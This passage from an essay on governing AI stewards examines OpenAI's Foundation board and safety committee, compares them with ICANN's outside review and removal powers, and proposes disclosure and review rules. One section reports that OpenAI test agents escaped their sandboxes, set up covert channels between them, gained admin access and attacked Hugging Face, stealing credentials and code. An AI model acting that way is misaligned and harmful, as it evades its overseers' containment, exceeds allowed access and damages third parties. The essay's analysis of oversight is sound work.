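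Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, became the second separate director on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, when he joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). The *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy group's October scorecard, counts his appointment as meeting the minimum requirement. California's text calls for a "current" director to serve only on the Foundation's board, which could mean someone who was already a director in 2025. Delaware's version simply requires two directors who are not on the company's board, and Christiano clearly qualifies.

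His appointment brings relevant expertise to the safety committee but has little effect on votes of the full board. Nine of the 11 directors still sit on both boards. If a simple majority decides, Kolter and Christiano would need votes from four of those nine to remove a company director, and each of the four would be voting to remove a fellow company director or themselves.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

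The most serious test of this arrangement began in a testing environment, well before any release. OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of unreleased models by running them as agents, programs that can use tools and carry out long tasks by themselves. Each was supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated set of computers. Not For Private Gain (2026) pieced together the events from OpenAI's technical report, a conference talk and press coverage:

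| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents in separate sandboxes start exchanging messages on an improvised board |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders trace suspicious activity to a test but advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI repairs; a rebuild at about this time also erases the message board |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests, and the agents find another way to communicate |
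| A weekend in July | About 700 agents attack Hugging Face, the model-hosting site |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The company found that they had reached five customer datasets but had not affected other models or applications that customers use, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

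OpenAI had at least three chances to stop the tests before the attack, and it is unclear whether the safety committee heard about any of them. The committee has authority over how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so it could probably have stepped in. But its members are part-time directors who depend on the company for information, and the company had not understood what it was seeing. OpenAI has since said the committee is overseeing its investigation.

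A steward that supervises developers or runs its own tests should not rely on directors to notice such problems. It could require staff to report any loss of control to the committee within 24 hours, even if they don't think it is serious, and let the committee's own technical employee suspend the tests.

### The September criticism, OpenAI's answers and California's lawsuit

The authors of Not For Private Gain's September report work for two advocacy groups, Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. They went through 20 of OpenAI's promises one by one:

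| Their verdict | Promises |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partly compliant or uncertain | 2 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Too early to tell | 2 |

The eight presumptions of compliance are more telling than the three accusations because they show how little outsiders can check. In most of those eight cases, the critics had no sign of a breach but also little or no public evidence of compliance. For instance, they could only presume that OpenAI's leaders meet the attorneys general, because nothing about those meetings is public. Even specialists who wanted to check OpenAI's promises could confirm only a quarter of them.

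The critics doubt whether the company puts safety first, whether it gives the Foundation enough resources, and whether most of its directors are independent. They found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help the safety committee oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". The critics also noted that six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The memorandum lets the company's board decide whether such ties matter.

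They also criticised OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe to release. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year, but the version in force was 17 months old and did not mention the new corporate structure. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower framework to comply with the law. The critics fear that OpenAI will treat only the second framework as binding, because California can fine the company for breaking it.

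OpenAI has mostly responded by describing repairs. In August it said it would isolate its tests better, restrict their internet access, add monitoring and update the Preparedness Framework. It also paused some work on its next model. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, cited those safeguards and the technical and independent reports the company had published. He also said that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge, which is partly fair because Anthropic's and Meta's models had also got into other organisations' systems. But OpenAI does not explain in any of these answers what the safety committee knew before July.

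The first annual report could have explained it, but Not For Private Gain found none in September, and there was no sign of one by early December, more than a month after the restructuring's first anniversary. The memorandum's only deadline is "at least annually", so OpenAI might argue that it has until the end of the year. The only content the memorandum specifies is progress towards the mission, which would let OpenAI fill the report with its charitable work, such as the People-First AI Fund.

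On 16 November California sued the Foundation and the company. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed Attorney General Bonta's investigation. OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests. It had publicly disclosed 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua. No court has ruled on the allegations.

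The suit relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to ordinary businesses as well as charities, so Bonta could probably have brought a similar case against a developer with no nonprofit. The 2025 terms gave his office regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders, but he still needed a subpoena to investigate the incidents. He says OpenAI's response contained little more than public material.

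### How ICANN's outside checks work

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is closer to a neutral steward. This California nonprofit coordinates the internet's domain names, such as those ending in .com and .org, without owning the websites that use them. Until 2016, a contract with the US government gave officials some influence over it. When the contract ended, ICANN changed its bylaws to give outsiders more power.

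Anyone harmed by an ICANN decision can ask for an independent review if they think the decision broke ICANN's bylaws. The two sides first try to settle. If they fail, a panel of outside arbitrators, normally three, examines whether ICANN followed its own rules. The panel can't replace ICANN's decision with one it prefers, but its rulings have been binding since 2016. ICANN pays for the panel, and each side usually pays its own lawyers.

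The first completed case concerned .xxx, a domain for pornography. In 2010 a panel found that ICANN had not applied its own policies neutrally when it rejected the domain. The ruling was only advisory at the time, but ICANN approved .xxx the following year. In 2019 ICANN removed the limits on .org prices, although nearly all of the more than 3,000 public comments had opposed the change. The domain seller Namecheap challenged the decision, and in 2022 a panel found that ICANN had broken its transparency rules.

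ICANN's community can also act against the board directly. The community has five groups, which represent regional internet registries, managers of national domains, organisations concerned with general domains such as .com, governments, and individual users.

- To reject a budget, four groups must vote for rejection and no more than one may object. A caretaker budget then applies, so ICANN can keep working during the dispute.
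- To remove a director whom one of the groups chose, that group needs a three-quarters vote of its own.
- To remove a director whom the nominating committee chose, three groups must agree and no more than one may object.
- To remove the whole board, four groups must agree and no more than one may object.

These rules make it hard for one group to paralyse ICANN. They also let any two groups save a budget by not voting to reject it.

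### Why ICANN refused the sale of .org

In November 2019 the Internet Society, a nonprofit, agreed to sell the organisation that runs .org to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. More than ten million websites used the domain, many of them belonging to charities. The charities feared higher prices and thought a profit-seeking owner might give in more easily to governments that wanted a critic taken offline. Ethos offered to limit price rises and to set up a council to protect users. The Internet Society said the money would give it a permanent endowment.

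ICANN could stop the sale because its contract with the .org registry required its consent to a change of control. It put off the decision several times while opponents campaigned. On 15 April 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, urged ICANN to refuse. He pointed out that his office supervises ICANN as a California charity and might take action. The board refused on 30 April, partly because the registry would have lost its nonprofit owner and had to carry $360 million of debt.

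The letter's effect is hard to judge, since the board had heard many of the same objections for months. But a contract, a public campaign and a regulator blocked the sale, rather than any of the formal powers created in 2016. A steward that lets a company run its registry or certification service should put the same right of consent into the contract, and should announce any proposed sale early enough for people to object.

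### How often anyone has used these powers

| Power | Who holds it | Known uses |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a model's release | OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | Two formal requests by May 2026 |
| Remove a company director | OpenAI Foundation | None since the 2025 restructuring |
| Take OpenAI to court over safety | California's attorney general | Once, over the Hugging Face attack |
| Review a decision independently | Arbitrators in ICANN cases | Roughly two dozen cases since 2008 |
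| Reject a budget | ICANN's community | None |
| Remove a director | ICANN's community | None |
| Refuse a registry's change of control | ICANN's board | Rare; .org is the best-known case |

People use the right to appeal much more than the right to remove leaders. A single company can start an ICANN review, but four groups with different interests must agree to reject ICANN's budget. An unused power may still work as a threat, because a board that knows its budget could be rejected has reason to consult people first. The power may also go unused because it is too hard to use. We can't tell from the record which explanation is right, so a steward should not count on removal powers alone.

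### Delay and capture by organised groups

Many nonprofit leaders would object that more outside control slows decisions and gives power to whoever is best organised. Much in ICANN's history supports this objection.

A review that takes years would be useless to a developer waiting for a safety mark, and ICANN's reviews can take that long. In 2016 a company won the right to run the .web domain at auction for $135 million, with money from Verisign, which runs .com. Afilias, a losing bidder, asked for an independent review in 2018. Two and a half years later the panel found that ICANN had broken its rules by failing to decide whether the winning bid was valid, and sent the question back to the board. A second review began in 2023.

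Most of the companies that have asked for reviews wanted to sell domain names and could afford specialist lawyers. Ordinary internet users have the same right to ask for a review, but they seldom have enough at stake to use it.

Public elections have been easy for organised groups to influence. In 2000 ICANN let internet users around the world elect five directors. About 34,000 people voted, fewer than half of those who had completed registration. Companies and national groups ran registration drives. In the Asia-Pacific region, where there were especially many Japanese voters, an executive of the Japanese company Fujitsu won. ICANN abandoned direct elections two years later.

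Regulators also have their own interests. The first promise in California's memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, which is good for California but does little for the rest of humanity.

These are strong reasons not to let outsiders run a steward or veto its everyday decisions, but much weaker reasons not to let them see records and ask for a review, because reading a safety report doesn't delay anyone. The OpenAI case also shows that keeping outsiders away is risky, since people at Hugging Face, rather than OpenAI, first made the July attack public.

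A review should be reserved for decisions that could do serious damage. Suppose each one costs $60,000, including the cost of waiting, that one decision in 20 is wrong, and that reviewers correct half of the wrong ones. A review then pays for itself only if a wrong decision would do at least

$60,000 / (0.05 × 0.5) = $2.4 million

of harm. That rules out reviewing most grants, but a mark that hospitals rely on could easily qualify.

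Deadlines would prevent much of the delay. Reviewers could have 30 days to report on a safety mark. If they missed the deadline, the steward's decision could stand unless it allowed a risky release. To limit capture, a general complaint about the steward could require support from two different groups, such as grantees and consumer organisations. A person directly harmed by a decision should be able to appeal alone, with the steward paying the panel's costs.

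### What to publish each year

| What to publish | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| Directors, who chose them and their other posts | Whether the same people control the steward and a company it supervises |
| Votes and minutes, with private details removed | Who decided, and who disagreed |
| Audited accounts, large funders and dealings with related companies | Who could put pressure on the steward |
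| Every grant, mark, refusal and waiver | Whether insiders do better than others |
| The total number of safety incidents, and how many the steward has described publicly | How much remains hidden |
| Each time a safety committee asked for a delay, with the reason and the result | Whether the committee uses its powers |
| Staff and money for oversight | Whether part-time directors have help |
| Complaints, the time they took and their outcomes | Whether appeals work |
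| Every public promise, with evidence that the steward has kept it | Whether anyone has to presume compliance |

The bylaws should set the publication date and the contents, since OpenAI's agreement leaves both vague. Someone outside the steward should confirm the incident count, because other outsiders can't check it without knowing about the incidents. If describing an incident would help attackers, the steward could count it immediately and publish the details after the repair.

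### What should trigger an outside review

Boards are least likely to ask for a review when they have most reason to fear one, so the bylaws should make it automatic in certain cases:

- a model that the steward funded or certified causes serious harm, or an AI system escapes the steward's own tests
- the steward withholds a safety result for more than 30 days
- it plans to sell or license an important asset to a founder, donor or related company
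- it changes its purpose or weakens the powers of an outside group
- it removes several maintainers at once, as Ruby Central did
- two independent directors resign within a year
- the annual report is more than 60 days late
- two of the steward's outside groups ask for a review.

The board should settle the pool of reviewers before any incident. It could approve a list of ten each year, with the consent of its public-interest directors, and draw three by lot when an incident occurs. Reviewers would need the right to see emails and test logs, question staff in private and publish their report on a fixed date. Emergency measures shouldn't wait for the reviewers, who can examine them afterwards.
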